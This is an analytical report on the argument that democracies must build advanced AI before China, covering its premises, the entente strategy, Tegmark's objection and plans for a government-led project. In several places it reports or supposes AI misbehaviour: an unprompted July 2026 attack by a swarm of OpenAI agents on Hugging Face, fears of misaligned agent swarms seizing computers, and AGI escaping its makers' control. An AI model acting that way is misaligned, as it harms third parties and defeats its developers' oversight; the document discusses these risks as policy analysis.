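# The argument that democracies must build advanced AI before China

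## What the argument says and who makes it

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems, and many of the American officials who deal with them, argue that the United States and its allies must build advanced AI before China does. Otherwise, they say, an authoritarian government will control what may be the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is a form of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. American fears of losing such a contest go back to about 2017. Since then, the heads of rival AI companies, prominent investors and two US administrations have adopted versions of the argument.

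People who build AI give other reasons too, and these are easy to confuse with one another. In one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives three reasons for opposing a halt to AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first is the patriotic reason. It also differs from the common remark that someone else would build the technology anyway, because it depends on who would build it.

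### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is somewhat less capable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

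Compute is the computing power, mostly advanced chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Proponents of the argument link the two. In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. If that is right, a country that can keep chips from a rival can also hold back the rival's AI.

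A country's lead is how many months or years its best models are ahead of another country's. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind the United States. It put the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies had already proved. An advantage in chips is measured separately, in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, put American compute at about ten times China's.

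### The premises

Proponents seldom write the argument out in full. With the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give its first holder great power over everyone else, perhaps decisive power.
2. An authoritarian state would misuse that power.
3. China can build such AI and is trying to.
4. Democracies would build it better and use it better.
5. No reliable agreement to hold back is available.

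So democracies must build it first, and so capable people should help them do it.

Premise 1 has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument, but they lay out how AI is supposed to confer such an advantage. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up technological progress and economic growth, and a state far ahead in both could turn its superiority into military force. Many proponents add an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, so progress accelerates. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously.

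The weak form of the argument requires only that AI will matter greatly to national power. In a Wall Street Journal article, Amodei (2025) wrote that AI would likely become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". He expected that by 2027 frontier systems would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons.

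Premise 2 rests on the fear that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could make its own system of government permanent and spread it, leaving no free elections anywhere and whole populations under surveillance and control. The argument also needs premise 4, which is easier to overlook. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that a particular country *morally* ought to win. An official in Beijing could make the first claim about China. The moral claim holds only if the world would go much better if that country won. An engineer who sees the work as a service to democracy, and doesn't merely want their own country to win, needs the moral claim and therefore premise 4.

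Premise 3 makes two claims, one about ability and one about intention, and someone could accept either without the other. Tarun Chhabra (2025) made both when he testified to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that China's leadership knows where it is behind and is "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up and overtake.

Amodei has given the most careful statement of premise 5. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that a side which broke it gained no existential military advantage. He can imagine a ban on certain dangerous uses, shared testing for acute risks, a global standards body, and possibly limits on how fast AI improves itself. He thinks a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to reach, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. On this reading,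 the premise rules out the one agreement that would remove the need to race, but leaves narrower ones possible.

This report examines premises 1, 2 and 4 alongside the plans that rely on them most, in *The entente strategy for keeping democracies ahead* and *Proposals for a government-led project*. The evidence on premise 3 is in *Whether China is racing to build superintelligence*. *Whether rivalry makes racing the right choice* covers premise 5 and whether the prize in premise 1 is worth racing for. The last step, from what democracies must do to what a particular researcher should do, is a separate inference, covered in *How the argument turns work into a duty*.

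### Four versions

People who accept all five premises still disagree about what to do. The premises don't cover how dangerous it is to build advanced AI quickly or who should build it, and versions of the argument differ on these questions.

Critics describe the bluntest version of the argument as winning "at any cost." The day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page led to a letter about China's surging capabilities, with a five-point plan for victory. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, discusses the letter alongside an essay against AI safety regulation by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that the greatest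 single risk of AI is that China, not the West, achieves global dominance with it. Wang, at least, has since sounded less single-minded. By late 2026 he was running AI at Meta, and UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports him saying that people must never accept handing society over to AI.

Trump makes a shorter version of the argument. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, but said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating its dangers. If the dangers are small, there is little reason to give up any of the lead to reduce them.

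Even within this camp, though, people disagree about what counts as winning. For those who expect AGI soon, winning means reaching it first, so it makes sense to deny China chips. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American chips widely. Transformer quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks and Krishnan talk about a race but don't rely on the strong form of premise 1, so their version is closer to an ordinary contest for markets and influence.

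Until 2026, Amodei argued for a lead held by a coalition of democracies. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed what he called an entente strategy, in which the coalition stays ahead in AI, denies rivals key inputs, and offers benefits to states that join. In this version, companies build the AI and governments help mainly by controlling chips. Chhabra described the aim in his Senate testimony, saying the United States and its allies should maintain "as large of a lead as possible", without specifying how large a lead would be enough.

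Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that private companies can be left to build advanced AI. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* describes a government-led project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. He holds premise 1 in its strongest form, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", a view that easily leads to treating AI laboratories as defence installations.

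The newest version combines a lead over China with pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, drastically since about the summer, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. This is a fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

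Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still gives the patriotic reason for building, warning in the essay that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he now also wants the lead because it allows time for safety. According to Kumari, Amodei holds that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He thinks tighter chip controls could widen the lead over the next three to five years, which would allow more time for safety. Trump and Amodei both want America ahead of China, but they disagree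 over whether to use any of that advantage to proceed more cautiously.

### A reason that rivals share

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same case in *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), published in the Washington Post that July, some months before Amodei's entente essay. Altman wrote that either the United States and allied nations would advance a global AI that spreads its benefits, or nations and movements that do not share their values would use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he added. His choices do not include both sides holding back. He also warned that American leadership was far from guaranteed, which made the matter urgent.

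Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported that Altman contrasted "democratic AI" with "authoritarian AI". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists the four proposals he made alongside this contrast: strong security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI, and new models for setting global norms. He wanted an American-led coalition to carry them out.

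The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic give the same reason why a democracy has to lead in AI, even though Anthropic was founded by researchers who were alarmed at the pace of OpenAI's progress and left. The two firms have since competed for staff, customers and capital, and have often disagreed in public about regulation. Both stand to gain if Washington accepts the argument, as do chipmakers and defence contractors. That is a reason to check the premises independently, but it does not make any of them false.

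### From 2017 to December 2026

The argument took shape over about nine years. Most of the steps up to 2025 appear in Transformer's history:

- **2017.** China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles take notice at once.
- **2021.** The National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warns that the United States is not sufficiently prepared. It asks for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.
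- **October 2022.** The Biden administration imposes broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra, later Anthropic's witness in the Senate, is among the officials to whom reporters have traced the policy.
- **2024.** Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei publish their essays.
- **January 2025.** Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model. Wang's advertisement appears the next day.
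- **July 2025.** The White House issues an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction of AI infrastructure, and says that the United States and its allies must win.

Through 2025 the race framing mostly helped people who wanted to develop AI faster. In the summer of 2026, people who all claimed to want a democratic lead began to quarrel over it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China. A day later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

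Amodei's September essay took up the petition's phrase, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Governments were less receptive. On 14 September Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. *Trump* (2026), on the partisan conservative site RedState, reproduced the post with approval. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports China's response to the essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the slowdown as American containment and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Washington and Beijing did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting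 AI incidents, when Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month. Amodei welcomed it.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which sets out principles for federal legislation. These include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit meant to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. He also announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next flagship for six weeks or more, between November and January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed with both companies' view that the industry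 needs to slow down. OpenAI had already asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law.

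## The entente strategy for keeping democracies ahead

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do for medicine, poor countries and working life. The entente strategy takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay's fourth part, on peace and governance, and Amodei called it only his "current guess" at the best way forward. It has since become a policy programme with specific numbers. In 2026 Amodei also had to reconcile it with his new worry that AI was advancing too fast.

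### The plan of 2024

Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he saw no such tendency in politics. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which helps autocrats. If AI is to favour democracy, people will have to make it do so. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

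The plan has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its chip supply chain and scales quickly, which means training larger and larger models on more and more compute. It aims for a clear advantage, even a temporary one.
2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. It uses its better AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
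4. It offers a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries, which in return support its efforts to promote democracy.

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower administration's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Under his strategy, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated as more countries accepted the offer. Eventually they would be better off accepting it too, giving up competition with the democracies in return for the benefits and avoiding a fight with a stronger enemy. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He thought reaching it would take close cooperation between companies and governments and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance carrot and stick.

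The first two steps produce an advantage that may be temporary, and the other two must make it last. Amodei gave no estimate of how long this would take. A coalition a year ahead in AI models still has to build the weapons and win over the undecided countries before its rivals catch up or get around the chip controls.

There is also a problem with what the coalition would offer its worst adversaries. In the same part of the essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will give people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments cannot block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The Chinese Communist Party can read the essay too, and if accepting the bargain means letting in the tools of its own overthrow, it has a good reason to keep competing, even from a weak position.

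### The RAND draft

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute that has advised the American military since the 1940s, and that the paper laid out roughly the plan he was describing. He named no authors. RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title since.

The most similar published proposal came out two months later, when Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to start working very hard with its allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The subtitle includes the phrase "coalition defense". The four authors included Jason Matheny, RAND's president at the time, and Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on AI. There is no evidence that their report grew out of the draft, and by then the idea was common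 enough in Washington that two groups could easily have reached it separately.

RAND's researchers hold differing views. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race to AGI would seriously endanger American security. They think the danger comes from the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on ideas that stabilized the Cold War nuclear standoff, they want the United States to make its AI industry resilient so that the country could survive a rival's breakthrough.

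"Entente" had a different meaning in a RAND exercise about how Washington should respond to AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente *with* China.

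### A lead measured in months

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained his fears at greater length. He argued that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove that limit. A state whose military alone controlled a country of geniuses could also overpower other states, which he compared to humans fighting mice. And because each generation of AI can help build the next, the leading state might keep extending its lead.

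Amodei considered the objection that nuclear weapons already deter conquest, but he was not sure they would continue to. Powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A state might also take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any single moment when a nuclear response was obviously justified. He conceded that none of this may be feasible, but thought the stakes were too high to take the chance.

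Amodei's first recommendation was to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that someone would probably build the first powerful AI in those years. He rejected the view, which David Sacks had promoted in the White House, that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

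Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible scenarios for that year. It argues that a company with more compute can train bigger models and run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. As AI systems take over more of this research, a company with more compute also has more researchers. An advantage in chips therefore grows into an advantage in methods, and then into a durable lead.

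Anthropic argues that Chinese models are so close behind because Chinese labs have excellent staff and make up for their shortage of compute in two ways. The first is to smuggle restricted chips or use them remotely. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The second is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese labs collect these outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

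If Washington and its allies stopped both practices, Anthropic wrote, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the good scenario, China gets the equivalent of a 2028 American model only in 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, its labs stay a few months behind, and the government makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster. To show how large the compute gap could be, Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

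An elevenfold advantage in chips is close to the tenfold advantage that Astral Codex Ten thought America already had in November 2025. A year later, ChinaTalk still put the gap between the two countries' best models at only six or seven months. So far, a very large advantage in chips has come with a modest lead in models. Anthropic would attribute this to smuggling and distillation, and ChinaTalk gives that view some support by estimating that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China were cut off from American models and methods. However, that estimate is near the bottom of Anthropic's range, and it assumes more than export controls can deliver, since no law will stop Chinese engineers from noticing which approaches have worked in America.

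Anthropic was uneasy about the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line" after which one side has won for good. It expected a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. The correction is sensible but fits badly with the rest of the paper. Anthropic also expected people to look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and warned that the chance to lock in a lead would not last. If leads compound as it described, at some point the country behind can no longer catch up, which is in effect a finish line. If there is no such point, a coalition that fell a few months behind could recover and would have less reason to hurry.

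### How a lead could buy safety

The strategy described so far is about power. Since 2026, Amodei has put more emphasis on how a lead could also be used to make AI safer.

In its simplest form, the argument is that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. If Chinese labs are one month behind, an American company that spends three months testing a model loses its lead. If they are two years behind, it can run the same tests and stay ahead. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic argued in May that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

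Anthropic also argued that frontier AI development itself would be less safe if China led it. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when attacked with a common method for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These findings are a reason to want careful developers in front, but they don't show that a company with a longer lead would use it to be careful.

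A lead is also meant to help in negotiation. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they will go best while America has a large advantage, because Washington will then have more to offer and more to withhold. Cold War history is ambiguous on this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when America had many more warheads, but they agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. A government that is behind has a motive to negotiate, but it also has a motive to keep building until it can negotiate as an equal.

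### Slower, and further ahead

In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought chip controls would make a slight slowdown possible at most. By September he was writing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

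Amodei argued that extra time had become more useful than it would have been in 2023, when people called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compared slowing down to study their misbehaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn from them. He thought that if companies used an extra year or two to improve alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown could leave companies with their commercial advantage and the United States with its lead.

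Slower progress and a wider lead are compatible goals, because a country can slow down and still pull further ahead if its rival slows down more. Suppose the coalition leads by *L* months and wants to keep a margin of *m* months, and China continues at its own pace. American companies can then delay their work by up to *L* − *m* months. Better chip controls increase *L* and so allow a longer delay.

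Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, so a one-year delay would use up between half and all of it. If the lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, the same delay would put America behind. The lead might shrink by less than the length of the delay, since Chinese labs learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if those models stopped improving, but estimates of this effect differ.

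In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he expects tighter chip controls to widen America's lead over three to five years. If both estimates are right, America will most need that buffer while it is still small.

The two programmes also interfere with each other. In May, Anthropic expected the American lead to grow partly because AI systems would help build their successors. The speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November would give up some of the compounding progress that was supposed to keep democracies ahead. Chinese companies could continue, though with fewer chips, unless their government also accepted the limit.

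The last step of the September plan, coordination with China, matters more than its place in the order suggests. In November Amodei described it as pursuing coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The 2024 plan needed no agreement with China until the coalition had won. The 2026 version needs some cooperation while China can still compete, and seeks it from a government it is trying to deprive of chips. Beijing first responded by calling the plan a Cold War script. But China agreed to the incident hotline that same month with the chip controls still in place, so at least narrow agreements are possible under them.

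### Tegmark's objection

In October 2024, soon after Amodei's essay came out, Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, published a reply titled *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. He objected to the entente strategy's instruction to scale quickly. If America races to build AGI, he argued, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He also argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first AGI will probably escape its makers' control, whichever country they work for.

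Tegmark concluded that the term "arms race" is misleading, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the competition over AI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, so being ahead doesn't help.

His argument depends on his claim about control, which he supported with several reasons. Companies mostly train models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other systems, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. Leading companies spent far less on control than on capability, and members of their safety teams kept resigning over it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for control.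 He argued that a company with a workable plan would have no reason to keep it secret, because if a competitor built AGI first, the company would want that competitor to be able to control it.

The Hugging Face attack, which helped change Amodei's mind about pace, has since given Tegmark some support. It was the kind of failure he predicted, though it did little damage and the agents behind it fell well short of AGI.

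Amodei still rejects the strongest form of the objection. In the January essay he wrote that people who think powerful AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that theories of this kind have a poor record of predicting what AI systems do. He accepted a weaker version, that AI systems are unpredictable, that some of their odd behaviour will be destructive, and that the chance of disaster is real. In November he added that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

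Tegmark would reply that the race determines how careful anyone can be. Anthropic partly agrees, since its May paper warned about this pressure. But Anthropic thinks a large lead relieves the pressure, while Tegmark thinks trying to get one creates it.

I doubt a lead over China could settle this on its own, because American companies are also racing one another. An American firm gains little freedom from a two-year lead over Chinese firms if rivals in its own city are three months behind. Amodei recognized this in January, when he proposed a common legal framework to deal with competition within the democracies and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures. Until such a framework exists, a lead over China gives companies time, but nothing obliges them to use it for safety.

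Tegmark instead wants countries to go full speed ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and to forbid AGI until its makers can offer quantitative safety guarantees like those that regulators require for jet engines. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and later to jointly press other countries to do the same. This would work if both governments believed that AGI would escape control. But a government that trusted its engineers to control AGI would see the other side's ban as an opportunity to get ahead.

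An early commenter on the essay saw the crux as a choice between two catastrophes, loss of control and near-permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held those views could think Tegmark largely right about the danger and still want democracies to build advanced AI first.

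### Whether the coalition would restrain itself

Even critics who accept that somebody will control advanced AI can doubt that the entente's members would use it well. Current Affairs magazine called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", a story in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. It objected that he was refining a terrible power and handing it to the American military, under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. This is an objection to premise 4 of the race argument, that democracies would use AI better. A democracy can treat foreigners brutally, and it can also stop holding fair elections.

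In his January list of the actors he worries about most, Amodei ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but these partly depend on governments needing many people to cooperate, and AI tools need very few people to operate them. He added that some democracies are already eroding these safeguards. He compared a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

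He proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would entirely rule out mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. He doubts that existing American law is enough, because the government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution, and AI could now transcribe the recordings and work out who is loyal. He would support new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. He wants caution and oversight in the use of autonomous weapons and AI-made strategy, possibly with a role for branches of government other than the executive, because he fears that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's help. He also wants an international taboo on such abuses, the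 worst of which could count as crimes against humanity.

These limits would protect Americans from their own government, but would do little to protect a country facing the coalition's "robust military superiority". They also depend on enforcement by the same governments whose restraint is in doubt. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a company can insist on such limits by itself.

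Other members of the coalition might hold the strongest one in check, but in the good scenario of Anthropic's May paper, every frontier lab is American, so the allies' influence would have to come from elsewhere. They have some because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which modelled the cost of building data centres in different countries, concluded that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Allies who could withhold chipmaking machines or electricity would have a say in what America did with its lead. Amodei's plan does not cover how they would use that influence, or what would happen if the member with all the frontier models stopped being democratic.

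Private companies would own the models. Amodei also included AI companies on his list of dangerous actors, though he said this was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They control large data centres, know more than anyone about how to use frontier models, and can influence millions of people every day. He wants the public and governments to watch them closely, but the entente strategy leaves them in charge of building the technology.

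## Proposals for a government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over building superintelligence from the companies, in a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that produced the atomic bomb. In June 2024 he predicted that such a programme would exist by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended one. By December 2026 the White House had compared one of its AI programmes to the Manhattan Project and had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", but neither the programme nor the force was building superintelligence.

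### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI saw this as leaking (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis). He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, so he stands to gain if investors come to share his expectations.

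In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but his argument depends more on what happens next. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, he imagines its owner running a hundred million copies, which would make a decade's progress in a year and soon design systems far smarter than any person. He thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

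Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The part about AI speeding up its own development looks stronger now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because coding agents do a crucial part of AI engineering. They also report sceptics' warning that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

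In *IV. The Project*, the chapter that sets out the state programme, Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can be trusted with technology like this. His first concern is that a trained model can be stolen by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. American researchers could then build the technology first and immediately lose their advantage. He says that, in some sense, the need for security is enough by itself to make a government project necessary.

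Even a perfectly secure company would worry Aschenbrenner, because he thinks a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government. He has little faith in the companies' own checks. He writes that their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Democracies have long put their most powerful weapons under elected governments, and Aschenbrenner sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently.

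He also doubts that competing companies would be careful. They might need to use some of America's lead to solve safety problems, but none could risk slowing down unless the others did too. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests on a new model might look ambiguous, and its developers might want three more months, while spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to decide what to do in such a case. He isn't confident that officials would decide well, but he thinks leaving the decision to start-ups comes close to "praying for the best".

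Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that the project is coming whether or not anyone likes it, as "not normative, but descriptive". That would leave only a few questions open, such as when it starts, which countries join and whether the people running it are competent. Yet most of the chapter gives reasons to want a state project, which he calls "the only way". A reader can accept either the forecast or the recommendation without the other.

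### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner thinks the government would respond to AI much as it responded to Covid in early 2020, when it did almost nothing for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. He expects officials in Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI companies could also alarm them.

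The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge their efforts. He puts the word in quotation marks himself and compares the merger to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the intelligence explosion would begin by 2028 or 2029.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls Aschenbrenner's proposal the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner says the government need not literally nationalise the AI companies. He thinks they could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. Shareholders might keep their shares, but the state would decide what to build, who could work on it and who could use it. Private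 companies would pursue civilian uses once the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner proposes two groups of foreign partners. Close allies would help build the technology under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain. A wider group, including some non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with superintelligence. Amodei proposes similar incentives, but Aschenbrenner says more bluntly that the United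 States would enforce the non-proliferation regime if necessary.

### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security consequences of trade with China. In November 2024, all twelve members approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The top recommendation of its 32 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

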